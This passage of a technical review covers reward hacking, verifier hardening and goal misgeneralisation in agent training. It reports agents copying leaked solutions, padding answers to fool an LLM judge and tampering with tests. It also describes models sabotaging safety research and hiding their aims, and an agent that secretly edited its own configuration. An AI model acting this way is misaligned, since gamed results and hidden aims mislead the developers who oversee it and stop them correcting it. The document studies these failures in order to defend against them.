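Suppose the agent tries a task eight times and cheats successfully once. The cheat has an advantage of 1 if the seven honest attempts all fail, but only 0.43 if four of them succeed. Training therefore reinforces cheating most strongly on tasks the agent can't yet solve honestly.

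Maco-RL provides an example from real training. Zhang and colleagues trained language models with 27 billion parameters on a mixture of tasks, including CodeWorld, where the agent adds features to an existing program. In an initial screening, a related model failed all eight attempts at over 80% of the CodeWorld tasks. Some environments still contained copies of the finished code, in the version history or in files left over from building and installing the program.

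In one early run, agents exploited such copies in 12.33% of all CodeWorld attempts and 42.84% of those that earned a reward, so fewer than one attempt in six earned a reward without a copied solution. Agents did the same on two of the test benchmarks, which would make those scores too high as well. The researchers removed the leaks they found and protected the test files, but they don't report how often agents exploited leaks afterwards.

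A teacher can make the problem worse, as in the maze with a hole in its wall. Maco-RL's teacher devotes about 60% of its practice budget to tasks the agent has solved at least once, and favours those the agent solves about a quarter of the time. If an agent finds a leaked solution to a task it could not otherwise solve, the task moves into this group and the agent may get more practice at it. Choosing tasks by learnability has the same weakness.

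Froger and colleagues saw an agent learn to fool the language model that judged its answers. They used Gaia2's verifier as the reward for reinforcement learning, including on search tasks where only the agent's final answer can be checked. The agent began to fill its answers with increasingly complicated text that looked like code. The answers contained no useful information, but the judge accepted them. The researchers added a second check on the style of the answer, which was the same for all tasks, and report that it prevented exploitation in later experiments. They don't give exploitation rates with or without this check.

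A lenient grader can also harm training even if the agent finds no clever exploit. In Maco-RL's office tasks, a language model helped score the work and didn't penalise invalid commands enough. One attempt received full marks even though the software had rejected 90 of the agent's commands. Two training steps later, invalid commands appeared in all 256 office attempts used for training, and the reward soon collapsed.

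The researchers first deducted points for invalid commands and then also shortened the attempts, but each set of repairs only delayed the next collapse. Training stayed stable for the next 100 steps only when they added a rule that ended an attempt with zero reward after the first invalid command. The judge may not have been the only cause, because a similar collapse happened in another experiment when the researchers trained on one type of task at a time instead of mixing them.

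### What else the agent may learn

An agent that cheats on programming tasks may learn only a few tricks that stop working when someone fixes the verifier. The greater concern is *emergent misalignment*, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to other kinds that the training never rewarded.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They first taught a language model ways to cheat on programming tasks, either by training it further on documents that described them or by describing them in the prompt. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew were exploitable, and it learned to cheat, as expected.

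The researchers also tested the model in situations unrelated to passing tests, such as requests from people with harmful aims. Harmful behaviour increased as the model learned to cheat. When the model worked on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the project in 12% of attempts. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its reasoning included plans to appear aligned while hiding other aims.

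Ordinary safety training, based on chat conversations, made the model behave well in chats, but much of the misalignment remained when it worked as an agent. Preventing the cheating was effective, as was using more varied situations in safety training. A third effective measure was *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable. It reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated in more than 99% of cases.

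Inoculation prompting tells the model that a shortcut is allowed, so taking it is no longer a sign of bad intentions and the model has less reason to generalise from cheating to sabotage. This supports the idea that the link between cheating and wider misalignment depends on how the model interprets its own behaviour. But a model that has learned to cheat is still a poor programmer, so inoculation doesn't replace better verifiers.

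The design shows what can happen, but not how often it happens in normal training. The researchers chose exploitable tasks and supplied the information about cheating, and many of their tests used artificial situations designed to reveal misalignment. A model that finds an occasional flaw among thousands of sound tasks might learn something much milder.

Related experiments had similar results. *School of Reward Hacks*, by Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025), found that a model trained on examples of cheating on harmless tasks also showed other kinds of misaligned behaviour. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on a curriculum of exploitable environments that went from flattery to more serious cheating. In a small share of trials, the models then tampered with their own reward, although they had never practised this. Zeng and colleagues also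 cite an August 2026 statement by Anthropic for the claim that exploitable environments contribute disproportionately to misalignment. Anthropic also produced the 2025 study, so its statement isn't an independent replication.

Some evidence also suggests that cheating is not a single trait that carries over from one situation to another. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* compares four models on three tests of cheating. On ImpossibleBench, where a model can pass only by violating the written specification, the models cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks. On EvilGenie, another programming test, they cheated on at most 2%. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files more often than the other three models but cheated least on ImpossibleBench. Whether a model takes one kind of shortcut is therefore a poor guide to whether it will take another. These findings don't contradict the Anthropic result, which compares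 a model before and after training, but they make a simple link between cheating and general bad character less plausible.

### Attacking and repairing verifiers

Someone has to find a flaw before anyone can fix it, and human reviewers are too slow for thousands of tasks. Zeng and colleagues let language models do both jobs. Their method works as follows:

1. The system moves the verifier to a separate workspace and copies over only the files that make up the agent's answer.
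2. An attacking model reads the verifier's code and tries to pass without doing the task.
3. If it succeeds, a second model proposes a repair to the verifier, the agent's workspace or the list of copied files.
4. The system accepts the repair only if a reviewing model approves it, all known honest solutions still pass, and a fresh agent can solve the task honestly.
5. The attacker tries again, for up to 15 rounds.

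The researchers used relatively weak models for this work (GPT-5.6 Luna for most tasks), then tested the repaired verifiers with stronger models. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which Claude Opus 5 cheated successfully when instructed to, with three attempts per task. KernelBench tasks involve writing fast programs for graphics processors.

| Tasks | Attacker sees verifier's code | Original | Separate workspace | After repairs |
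|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (102 tasks) | No | 69.9 | 30.1 | 12.1 |
| Terminal-Bench | Yes | 99.3 | 96.1 | 63.1 |
| SETA (155 tasks) | No | 90.1 | 62.8 | 35.1 |
| SETA | Yes | 98.9 | 95.1 | 74.2 |
| KernelBench (53 tasks) | No | 93.1 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| KernelBench | Yes | 98.1 | 92.5 | 81.1 |

The separate workspace was very effective against agents that couldn't see the verifier's code. It also blocked most of the publicly known tricks, many of which tamper with the tools that run the tests. After the researchers described these tricks to Opus 5, its success rate on Terminal-Bench was 95.4% without the separate workspace, 18.3% with it, and 5.2% after repairs.

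Separation hardly helped against an agent that could read the code. The repairs helped more, but Opus 5 still succeeded in most of these attempts. On Terminal-Bench, it found at least one way to cheat on 72% of the repaired tasks. This is a harsher test than most training, where the agent doesn't see the verifier's code. But an agent that attempts similar tasks thousands of times can learn a lot about a verifier from its rewards alone, so the risk in training may be somewhere between the two conditions.

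Repeated attacks exposed flaws that a single round of repair missed. In one programming task, the attacker first replaced the real tests with its own. After the repair, it interfered with the code that compared the results, and later it prepared answers for the known test cases. The researchers also tried repairing the verifier just once, using up to 15 attacks collected in advance. On this task, Opus 5 beat the verifier repaired once in all three attempts and the one repaired repeatedly in none. Across Terminal-Bench, with access to the code, it beat the verifiers in 72.5% of attempts after the best single repair and 63.1% after repeated repairs.

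The success rate of these attacks fell from 96.1% to 76.8% in the first two rounds, but only by about another 14 points over the next 13 rounds. The whole process cost an average of $1.45 per task on Terminal-Bench and $4.42 on KernelBench, not counting some of the model calls. At these prices, developers could afford to repair large collections of generated tasks.

A repair can also make a verifier too strict. On Terminal-Bench, Opus 5's success rate on honest attempts was 93.1% with the original verifiers and 91.2% after repairs. Without the three checks on repairs, it fell to 71.2%. In one case, a proposed repair accepted all 11 known solutions but rejected a new, equally valid one because the repair left out a file that the new solution needed. The fresh agent exposed the mistake. The checks worked less well on SETA, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest success rate fell from 92.5% to 84.5%.

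Adding a second judge is another defence, and Agent World Model's results suggest that grading with both code and a language model works better than using either alone. But a second judge adds little if the same answer fools both. Judges can also make the reported rates less reliable. In the hardening experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the attackers and also judged whether successful attacks were really cheating.

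Zeng and colleagues haven't yet trained an agent on the repaired tasks. They suggest running the attacks and repairs alongside training, so that the verifiers improve as the agent does. Before the repairs, Opus 5 could cheat on 295 tasks without seeing the code. After the repairs, all three of its attempts to cheat failed on 201 of those tasks, but the other 94 would still reward an agent for cheating.

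## Learning the wrong goal from a generated distribution

An agent can learn the wrong goal even in an environment with no bugs and a perfect verifier if the generator always pairs the intended goal with another feature. In CoinRun, the coin is at the right-hand end of every level, so running to the end earns the same reward as looking for the coin, and training reinforces both behaviors equally.

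### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues tested what agents learn from this coincidence. They trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps, then put the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still avoided obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin.

Counting the coins an agent collects can hide this failure, because the coin often lies in the agent's path. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent kept running past coins it could have collected, so it may have scored higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

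Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in a random position in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and larger shares helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah and colleagues, reports that an agent learned to find coins anywhere when they were spread evenly over the last 20% of the level during training. The problem was harder to correct in mazes. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner, and agents kept relying on its usual location until the region was quite large.

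A low score on altered levels doesn't prove that an agent has the wrong goal, since an agent that gets stuck also scores badly. Langosco and colleagues therefore compare two explanations of the agent's path τ. One is that the agent was heading for some goal, and the other is that it was following a simple rule without a goal. They call it goal misgeneralisation if the test reward is low and, on average,

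p(τ | some goal) > p(τ | no goal)

In a 20-by-20 grid, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position came from a goal-seeking agent. For a path from a policy that mostly wandered at random, the probability was 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so in the games the researchers relied on the agents' behaviour instead.

They also found that one agent can learn two different proxies. The value function, which predicts future return, gave high values near the wall at the end of a CoinRun level whether or not a coin was visible. If the policy had matched the value function, the agent would have stayed at the wall. But when they made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through in all 114 episodes in which it got there, because its policy had learned to go right.

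### Why an agent picks up one goal and not another

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough for the agent's skills to work in new situations, and some proxy must match the intended goal in training but not afterwards. A good generator provides this variety, so an agent trained on 100,000 levels can competently pursue the wrong goal.

An agent is more likely to learn a proxy when the proxy is simpler than the intended goal or the agent can make progress on it more often. In the game Keys and Chests, for example, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key is a good strategy. On test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys.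 Some spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the icons in the corner of the screen that showed the keys they were carrying.

It is hard to predict which feature an agent will follow. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in 8-by-8 mazes to reach objects such as a red cross, then tested them on 276 pairs of objects. These agents generally followed shape more than colour.

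The agents' preferences were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent. In about 90% of the pairs they had not used to calculate the scores, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

The order of training also mattered. Brown and Young trained some agents on one goal and then on another, and the agents' preferences for features of the first goal persisted. When both goals shared a feature, such as colour, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the second goal's new features. A curriculum that starts with simple levels could therefore leave an agent with a lasting preference for whatever those levels had in common.

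The preference for the old goal object persisted partly because the second stage of these experiments contained only the new object, so agents lost no reward by keeping the old preference. A curriculum that put both objects in the same maze would penalise it.

### Levels that separate two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues turn this idea into a definition. Let V_true and V_proxy be a policy's average return under the intended goal and the proxy goal. A level θ is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that maximises V_proxy(π; θ) also maximises V_true(π; θ). It is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that maximises V_proxy(π; θ) falls short by more than C under the intended goal:

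V_true(π; θ) < max over π′ of V_true(π′; θ) − C

A mouse trained to find cheese may have learned to go to the top left corner instead. A maze with the cheese in that corner is non-distinguishing. If the cheese is somewhere else the mouse can reach, the maze is distinguishing, because a mouse that goes to the corner and stays there earns full proxy reward but no reward for the cheese. If the cheese is walled in, the maze is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese is, because every policy earns zero reward for the cheese.

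The danger depends on the share of distinguishing levels in training (α) and in deployment (β). It is greatest when α is near 0 and β is near 1, because the agent then rarely practises on the kind of level it will mostly face.

### A loss of 0.01 in training

Domain randomisation tries to maximise the average return over a fixed distribution of levels, Λ_train. Real training stops somewhere short of the best policy, so suppose it ends within ε of the highest possible average. Returns lie between 0 and 1. The first theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues is that if α ≤ ε, some policy π satisfies both of these conditions:

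V_true(π; Λ_train) ≥ max over π′ of V_true(π′; Λ_train) − ε

V_true(π; Λ_deploy) < max over π′ of V_true(π′; Λ_deploy) − βC

This policy also pursues the proxy goal perfectly on Λ_deploy, the levels the agent meets after training.

Suppose 1% of the training mazes have the cheese away from the corner, and the mouse always runs to the corner. The mouse gets the best possible return in 99% of mazes. In the other 1% it loses at most 1 point per maze, so its average return is at most 0.01 below the optimum. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may keep this policy. If every maze after training has the cheese away from the corner, the mouse fails almost all of them.

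The theorem shows only that such a policy can remain after training. A policy that looks for the cheese also satisfies the first condition, and which of the two the network ends up with depends on what it learns more easily.

A proxy goal can go uncorrected in training when the levels where it fails are rare. Minimax regret removes this protection because a regret-maximising teacher can choose any distribution of levels after seeing what the student does. If the mouse always runs to the corner, the teacher can choose only the 1% of mazes where this fails, raising the average loss from at most 0.01 to as much as 1.

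The second theorem makes this precise. Suppose a policy's highest regret is within ε of the lowest that any policy can achieve:

max over Λ of regret(π; Λ) ≤ min over π′ of [max over Λ of regret(π′; Λ)] + ε

Then for every distribution Λ_deploy over the same set of levels,

V_true(π; Λ_deploy) ≥ max over π′ of V_true(π′; Λ_deploy) − ε

This guarantee holds because an agent that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy whose maximum regret is within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε on every level, so its average regret on any mix of those levels is also at most ε. This bound doesn't depend on the share α. If the teacher's levels fall short of the highest regret by up to η, the bound weakens from ε to ε + η.

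Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best on every possible mix of levels satisfies the minimax-regret condition. The objective therefore doesn't exclude any policy that is robust in this sense.

The guarantee is weaker for an agent that sees only part of a level. The possible shortfall grows from ε to ε + g, where g is the unavoidable regret on the worst levels minus the unavoidable regret on the levels the agent later meets. The T-shaped mazes described earlier have an unavoidable regret of 1 because the agent has to guess, while ordinary mazes have none. g is therefore 1, so an agent that never finds the cheese in an ordinary maze still satisfies the guarantee. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement like the one Beukman and colleagues developed for regret stagnation.

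### Testing regret in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three games on 13-by-13 grids:

- **Cheese in the Corner:** the cheese is usually in the top left corner, and the proxy is to go there.
- **Cheese on a Dish:** the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy is to go to the dish. The agent's observation repeats the dish's position six times and gives the cheese's position once, which makes the dish easier to learn.
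- **Keys and Chests:** most levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and the proxy is to collect keys. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

The researchers compared domain randomisation with two regret-based teachers, robust PLR and ACCEL. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Agents trained for 200 million steps in the first two games and 400 million in the third, then played 256 levels from the distinguishing generator.

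Each of these teachers used one of two regret scores. The estimated score was the same as earlier, the best return seen minus the average return. The exact score replaced the best return seen with the true maximum, which a program calculated from shortest paths. In Keys and Chests, the program compared 21,600 possible orders of collecting items for each level.

| Game | Share of distinguishing levels that domain randomisation needed | Results with regret-based teachers |
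|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | About 10% | All succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | About 1% | Succeeded at some shares where domain randomisation failed |
| Keys and Chests | About 10% | ACCEL succeeded with exact regret but did worse than domain randomisation with estimated regret |

In all three games, ACCEL with exact regret was robust at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, even 0.001%. The researchers' settings imply that a run in one of the first two games draws about 1.6 million random levels, so at 0.001% only about 16 would be distinguishing. Those few are enough because ACCEL makes edited copies of them. With domain randomisation and a 1% share, an agent in Cheese in the Corner met roughly 16,000 distinguishing levels and still learned to go to the corner.

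In the first two games, every method produced agents that did well on ordinary levels. On distinguishing levels, the agents with low returns for the cheese had high returns for the proxy, so the failures were not due to a lack of skill.

Longer training is a weak substitute for better level selection. The regret-based runs in the first two games took about 80 minutes, compared with 40 for domain randomisation, because scoring levels requires extra test runs. But extending domain randomisation to 1.5 billion steps in Cheese on a Dish helped only slightly. At the lowest shares of distinguishing levels, it still did worse than most regret-based methods had done after 200 million steps.

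The thresholds of 1% and 10% don't apply to other environments. In CoinRun, 2% was enough. Even within Cheese on a Dish, the result depended on how the maze was described to the agent. When the observation gave the dish's position only once, all methods were somewhat robust, including domain randomisation with a low share of unusual levels. A designer can't assume that adding unusual cases to 2% of levels will be enough.

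The regret-based teachers had weaknesses too. Tests with the cheese in 122 different positions showed blind spots where some agents failed to find it.

### When the regret estimate favours the wrong levels

Keys and Chests shows how an inaccurate estimate can make a regret-based teacher harmful. Suppose a student on a distinguishing level wastes its time on keys and opens exactly one of the three chests every time. Its best result equals its average, so its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is close to 2. On an ordinary level with three keys, the same student might open 2.5 chests on average and have once opened three. The estimated regret there is 0.5, so the teacher picks the ordinary level.

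Something like this seems to have happened in the experiment. A lucky attempt is much less likely when there are only three chests to find, so the best return so far is a poor estimate of the best possible return. ACCEL did worse than PLR here, probably because it could edit levels and so follow the misleading scores further.

Other regret estimates may miss proxy goals for a different reason. Positive value loss counts only results better than the student predicted. The CoinRun agents' value function predicted reward at the end wall even when there was no coin. An agent that runs to the wall and gets nothing does worse than predicted, so the level scores close to zero. A teacher using this score would skip the levels that could correct the agent.

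Learnability may be even less suitable. Suppose a mouse that runs to the corner finds the cheese by accident on 5% of its attempts at a distinguishing level. If success is worth 1, the true regret is 0.95, and subtracting the average return from the best return so far also gives 0.95. But learnability is only 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, compared with 0.25 for a maze the mouse solves half the time. A teacher that chooses levels by learnability would strongly prefer the half-learned maze, even if its cheese is in the corner.

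Learnability has worked well for teaching skills, and researchers increasingly use it in place of regret. Mitsides and colleagues, for example, chose it for their Craftax curriculum. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes regret and learnability as serving the same purpose in building environments. The two scores are similar when an agent has half-learned a skill, but they can lead to opposite choices of training environment when a competent agent has the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had studied whether learnability protects against goal misgeneralisation.

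The three grid worlds were small enough for a program to calculate regret exactly, which won't be possible for a warehouse robot or a customer-service agent. Mead and colleagues also report that the usual estimates of regret get worse as environments grow.

Replacing regret with low return does not solve the problem, because it brings back the hostile teacher, which favors unsolvable levels. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable at most of the proportions of distinguishing levels they tested. The agents failed even on mazes with the cheese in its usual place.

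### Levels the generator cannot produce

The second theorem covers only levels that the teacher can choose. If the code always puts the cheese in the corner, none of those levels is distinguishing.

In the main experiments, ACCEL could add or remove walls and move the mouse's starting position, but it could not move the cheese. It could copy distinguishing levels but not create them, so it failed when the original distribution contained none. When edits could move the cheese, or swap the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL succeeded even without distinguishing levels in the original distribution.

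This worked only because someone had made the cheese's position a parameter. A designer who thinks of that could also randomise the position directly, which would solve the problem without a teacher. Regret is most useful when an informative combination of parameter values is possible but rare, and nobody has noticed that it matters. A generator with 50 parameters might produce thousands of such combinations. The teacher would not need a list of proxies, because any policy that earns less reward than it could has regret.

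A policy can have zero regret on every level and still have learned a proxy. The agent trained to reach yellow diagonal lines could have had zero regret if every line in its generator was yellow. The researchers saw it choose the yellow gem only when they introduced a new object. Minimax regret therefore constrains an agent's behavior within a set of levels, but it can't determine the agent's behavior outside that set.

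*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this problem *goal-environment ambiguity*, where two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. In its example, an agent learns to judge whether code is correct. Two different goals could lead to the same verdicts throughout training but different verdicts on code designed to fool the agent.

### The reward has to be right in unusual cases

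Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward supports the intended goal on distinguishing levels. This assumption is easy to satisfy in a maze, where a line of code checks whether the mouse has reached the cheese, but harder when the verifier was itself trained on examples.

Suppose a verifier model learned to recognise success from videos in which the coin was always at the end of the level. It might reward an agent for reaching the end, whether or not the agent gets the coin. On a level where the coin is elsewhere, an agent that runs to the end would then have no regret under the verifier's reward, while one that stops for the coin may have a lot. A regret-maximising teacher would find that level and train the agent to ignore the coin, and the theorems would still hold, but for the verifier's reward rather than the intended one.

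Designers are also most likely to have overlooked something in unusual levels. The teacher can't distinguish a student that learned a proxy goal from one that learned the intended goal but was scored too low by a faulty verifier, since both have high estimated regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare cases and look for behaviour that is safe under that uncertainty.

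If the verifier is sound, minimax regret may become more useful as AI improves, because a more capable teacher should be better at finding rare levels where the student fails. But a more capable teacher would also be better at finding the verifier's mistakes, so this depends on verifiers improving at least as fast as teachers.

### World models and environments written as code

Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention world models as one way to train agents in a very wide range of situations. A world model could help if a user can ask for a coin in the middle of the level. But if two things nearly always appear together in the recordings it was trained on, its simulation of one without the other may be unreliable. The model would then be least accurate on the levels needed to tell which of two goals an agent has learned.

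In a world generated by a model like Genie 3, a teacher would also have to estimate the reward and the best possible return before it could calculate regret. Until someone shows that this works, the wide variety of possible prompts does not guarantee that an agent will avoid learning a proxy goal.

Environments written by language models have a different weakness, because one model's habits can appear in all of them. Agent World Model, for example, fills each database so that every task should be possible from the start. An agent trained only on such tasks could learn to always complete a transaction, when the intended goal is to do what the customer wants. These goals call for different actions if a customer asks for a jacket that is out of stock and doesn't want another colour. Training in five hundred more online shops wouldn't reveal the difference if every shop had the jacket in stock.

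A designer who notices this weakness can easily correct it by asking the model for tasks where the right answer is to do nothing. SPADE's instructions already include requests that no ordinary tool can fulfil.

SPADE's hint-based regret could also help find proxies that nobody has noticed. If a student always runs to the end of a text game, a hint that the coin may be elsewhere should raise its return a lot, giving the game high regret. But if the student almost always fails without the hint, the designer's full reward would be higher for an ordinary half-learned game, just as it was higher for the half-learned maze than for the never-solved one. Liu and colleagues measured SPADE's effect with benchmark scores, which measure the student's capability but not whether it learned any proxy goals.

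### Proxy goals in language models

Some evidence suggests that language models also pursue goals the task doesn't require. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts a test in which the model Gopher had to evaluate expressions and could ask for the values of unknown variables. It asked redundant questions even when there were no unknown variables. According to the paper, Gopher had learned to ask a minimum number of questions rather than to ask only when it needed an answer. An expression with no unknowns is a distinguishing level in the sense used here.

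*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language-model agent in a grid world. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the agent fetched the key and succeeded every time. But objects that looked like goals influenced its behaviour even when they had no use in the task. The researchers suspect the agent picked up associations in training, such as the link between keys and progress in games.

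If this is right, a proxy can come from text the model read before it entered a generated environment. A generator in which every key opens a door would then reinforce an existing habit, and weakening it would require levels with useless keys. The evidence is limited because it comes from a grid world and doesn't show whether a regret-based teacher would correct the habit.

A more direct test could use generated online shops. Researchers could make the cheapest product the right choice in 99% of tasks and have the customer ask for something else in the remaining 1%. They could then train one agent on random tasks, one on tasks chosen by learnability and one on tasks chosen by regret, and count how often each buys the cheapest product against the customer's wishes. Since the researchers would know the correct purchase in every task, they could calculate the exact regret and measure how much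 less protection a teacher provides when it has to estimate regret.

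## Human oversight of generated curricula

The online-shop test would work because researchers know in advance which proxy goal to look for. They can't write such a test for every habit that thousands of generated environments might teach, so people also have to check what the generator produces and what the agent learns from it. Researchers disagree about how well people can do this when a curriculum is designed to keep surprising them.

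### The case for endless novelty

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue that AI can surpass people across a wide range of tasks only if it keeps making discoveries. They call a system *open-ended* if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. In a generated curriculum, the products might be the levels, or the agent's policies at successive points in training.

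Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t products. The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later product T′ that is harder to predict:

average ℓ(t, T′) > average ℓ(t, T)

It is learnable if seeing more products always improves the prediction, so that for t < t′ < T

average ℓ(t′, T) < average ℓ(t, T)

A television that shows random noise soon stops being novel, because the observer learns all there is to know about the noise. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated channels, it stays novel but isn't learnable, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

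By this standard, existing curricula eventually stop producing novelty. Hughes and colleagues estimate that AdA's novelty began to level off after about a month of training, because its tasks were not rich enough and its network was too small. POET would stop once its agents could cross every terrain its parameters allow. Hughes and colleagues conclude that superhuman AI will need to generate its own experience, much as scientists propose and test hypotheses. A fixed dataset might in principle contain everything such a system needs, but they doubt anyone could collect it efficiently in advance, because what counts as novel depends on what the system has already produced.

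This is a good argument about discovery, but it doesn't fully support the title. A system that outperforms everyone at many tasks must do some things people wouldn't have predicted, but it doesn't have to keep surprising them forever.

Hughes and colleagues argue that if people can no longer follow what a system produces, it is no longer learnable for them, and so no longer open-ended from their point of view. They therefore treat human understanding and guidance as minimum requirements, and want work on safety and open-endedness to proceed together. Their argument gives developers a practical reason to keep a system understandable. But an observer can get better at predicting an agent's exploits without being able to prevent them. The novelty condition also implies that a reviewer who stops learning will find some later products harder to predict than anything so far.

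### Creativity and control

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) explains why open-ended search is hard to steer. The designer has an ideal objective, such as a helpful robot, but the algorithm's explicit incentives may only reward conditions that the designer hopes will lead to it. The agents that emerge then have their own incentives, which may differ from the algorithm's. For example, evolution selected for survival and reproduction, but it produced people who use birth control.

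Ecoffet and colleagues cite evidence both for and against people's ability to control open-ended processes. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations, which suggests that people can reshape the products of such a process afterwards. But the cane toads people released in Australia caused great ecological damage and did not solve the problem they were meant to solve. The researchers make few firm recommendations and say it is still unclear whether the tension between creativity and control can be resolved.

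One proposed experiment would partly measure how predictable a search is. Researchers would run a search for a while, copy it, and continue the copies with different random seeds. If the copies produced very different results, early checks would be a poor guide to later results. Another experiment would require a search to find as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that makes the agent crash into a wall. A crash in a simulator does no damage, so this restriction matters most for agents that learn in the real world or can reach it from their training environment.

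Strict control could make reviewers reject good strategies because they look strange. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line in a Go position where players learn to use only the third or fourth. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, as recalling that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. The move helped to win the game, and players have since adopted the idea. A reviewer who rejected every strange move would have rejected this one along with any real exploits. The rules of Go settle whether a strange move was good, but a faulty verifier may have to judge a strange action in a generated online shop.

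Most of the curricula described so far are less indirect than evolution. A teacher that chooses mazes, for example, does not change the code that rewards finding the cheese. The concern applies more strongly to methods like SPADE, in which a language model also writes the rules and the reward.

### Do these systems need safety work of their own?

According to Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, they do, because safety checks on a changing system expire. The researchers define the risk of a product A at time t as

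R_t(A) = expected harm from A, given what the observer knows at time t

A product is acceptably safe if this risk is at most some limit ε. A system can meet the limit with today's product and exceed it with a later one. The formula describes this problem clearly but doesn't show how often it happens.

Sheth and colleagues also claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety necessarily makes the third worse. Their main example is the agent platform OpenClaw, which reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days. Its community registry grew to over 5,400 skills, and an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. The example fits the claim but doesn't prove it. If reviewers can check 100 environments a day and a generator's daily output rises from 100 to 1,000, the share they check falls from all to a tenth. A better automated reviewer could raise that share without slowing the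 generator, so the trade-off is strict only when review capacity is fixed.

Critics might reply that open-ended methods make AI safer by exposing agents to more varied situations and revealing their weaknesses. Sheth and colleagues accept this benefit but argue that adaptability can also lead to failures in untested conditions. Others doubt that constraints on such systems can work, or fear that caution will delay useful applications. Sheth and colleagues answer that early safety work can prevent both harm and hasty regulation later. Their position is not entirely consistent, since they ask for the risks to be addressed "before further development" but also say they don't want to constrain development broadly.

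Another objection is that developers can end a curriculum, freeze the agent and test it before release. If they do, outdated safety checks are mostly a problem during training, unless the released agent keeps learning or can change its own instructions. In one report that Sheth and colleagues cite, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly task that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and its user noticed the change in behaviour only two weeks later.

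Both sides want safety research alongside work on open-endedness, so in practice they disagree mainly about how long human review can keep up. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes five levels. At the lowest, people judge each attempt. At the highest, which is still an ideal, the agent, rewards and environments all develop together. The survey warns that these three may adapt to one another while performance by any independent standard stagnates or declines. People who no longer judge each attempt therefore still need an independent way to check the process.

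### What a spot check can find

The simplest check is to read a random sample of environments. Suppose one in 1,000 teaches a harmful shortcut, and the collection is much larger than the sample. The probability of finding at least one bad environment among n is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

An audit of 300 environments has about a 26% chance of finding the problem. Raising that to 95% requires auditing about 3,000. If each environment has about 2,000 lines of code, the average in Agent World Model, reviewers would have to read about six million lines.

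The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every flaw. If they recognise only half, reviewing 300 environments gives a 14% chance of finding a flaw, and reaching a 95% chance requires reviewing about 6,000. Finding no flaws in 300 environments rules out, with 95% confidence, only flaw rates above about 1%, so 10,000 environments in a collection of a million could still be flawed.

Sampling environments at random also gives each one equal weight, whereas a teacher may keep replaying the flawed ones. Suppose flawed environments make up 0.1% of the collection but 5% of training episodes. If auditors draw episodes at random and inspect the environment behind each one, they need only 59 draws for a 95% chance of finding a flaw. They can also see what the agent did there, which may make an exploit easier to spot than it would be from the code. A small uniform sample of environments still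 helps catch flaws in those the teacher hasn't yet started replaying.

With a designer that learns, like SPADE's, auditors have to keep sampling throughout training, because most of the environments don't exist when it starts.

Auditors who inspect levels one at a time, however carefully, will miss a coincidence that runs through all of them, such as cheese that is always in the corner. To find it, they have to compare levels and check which features always appear together.

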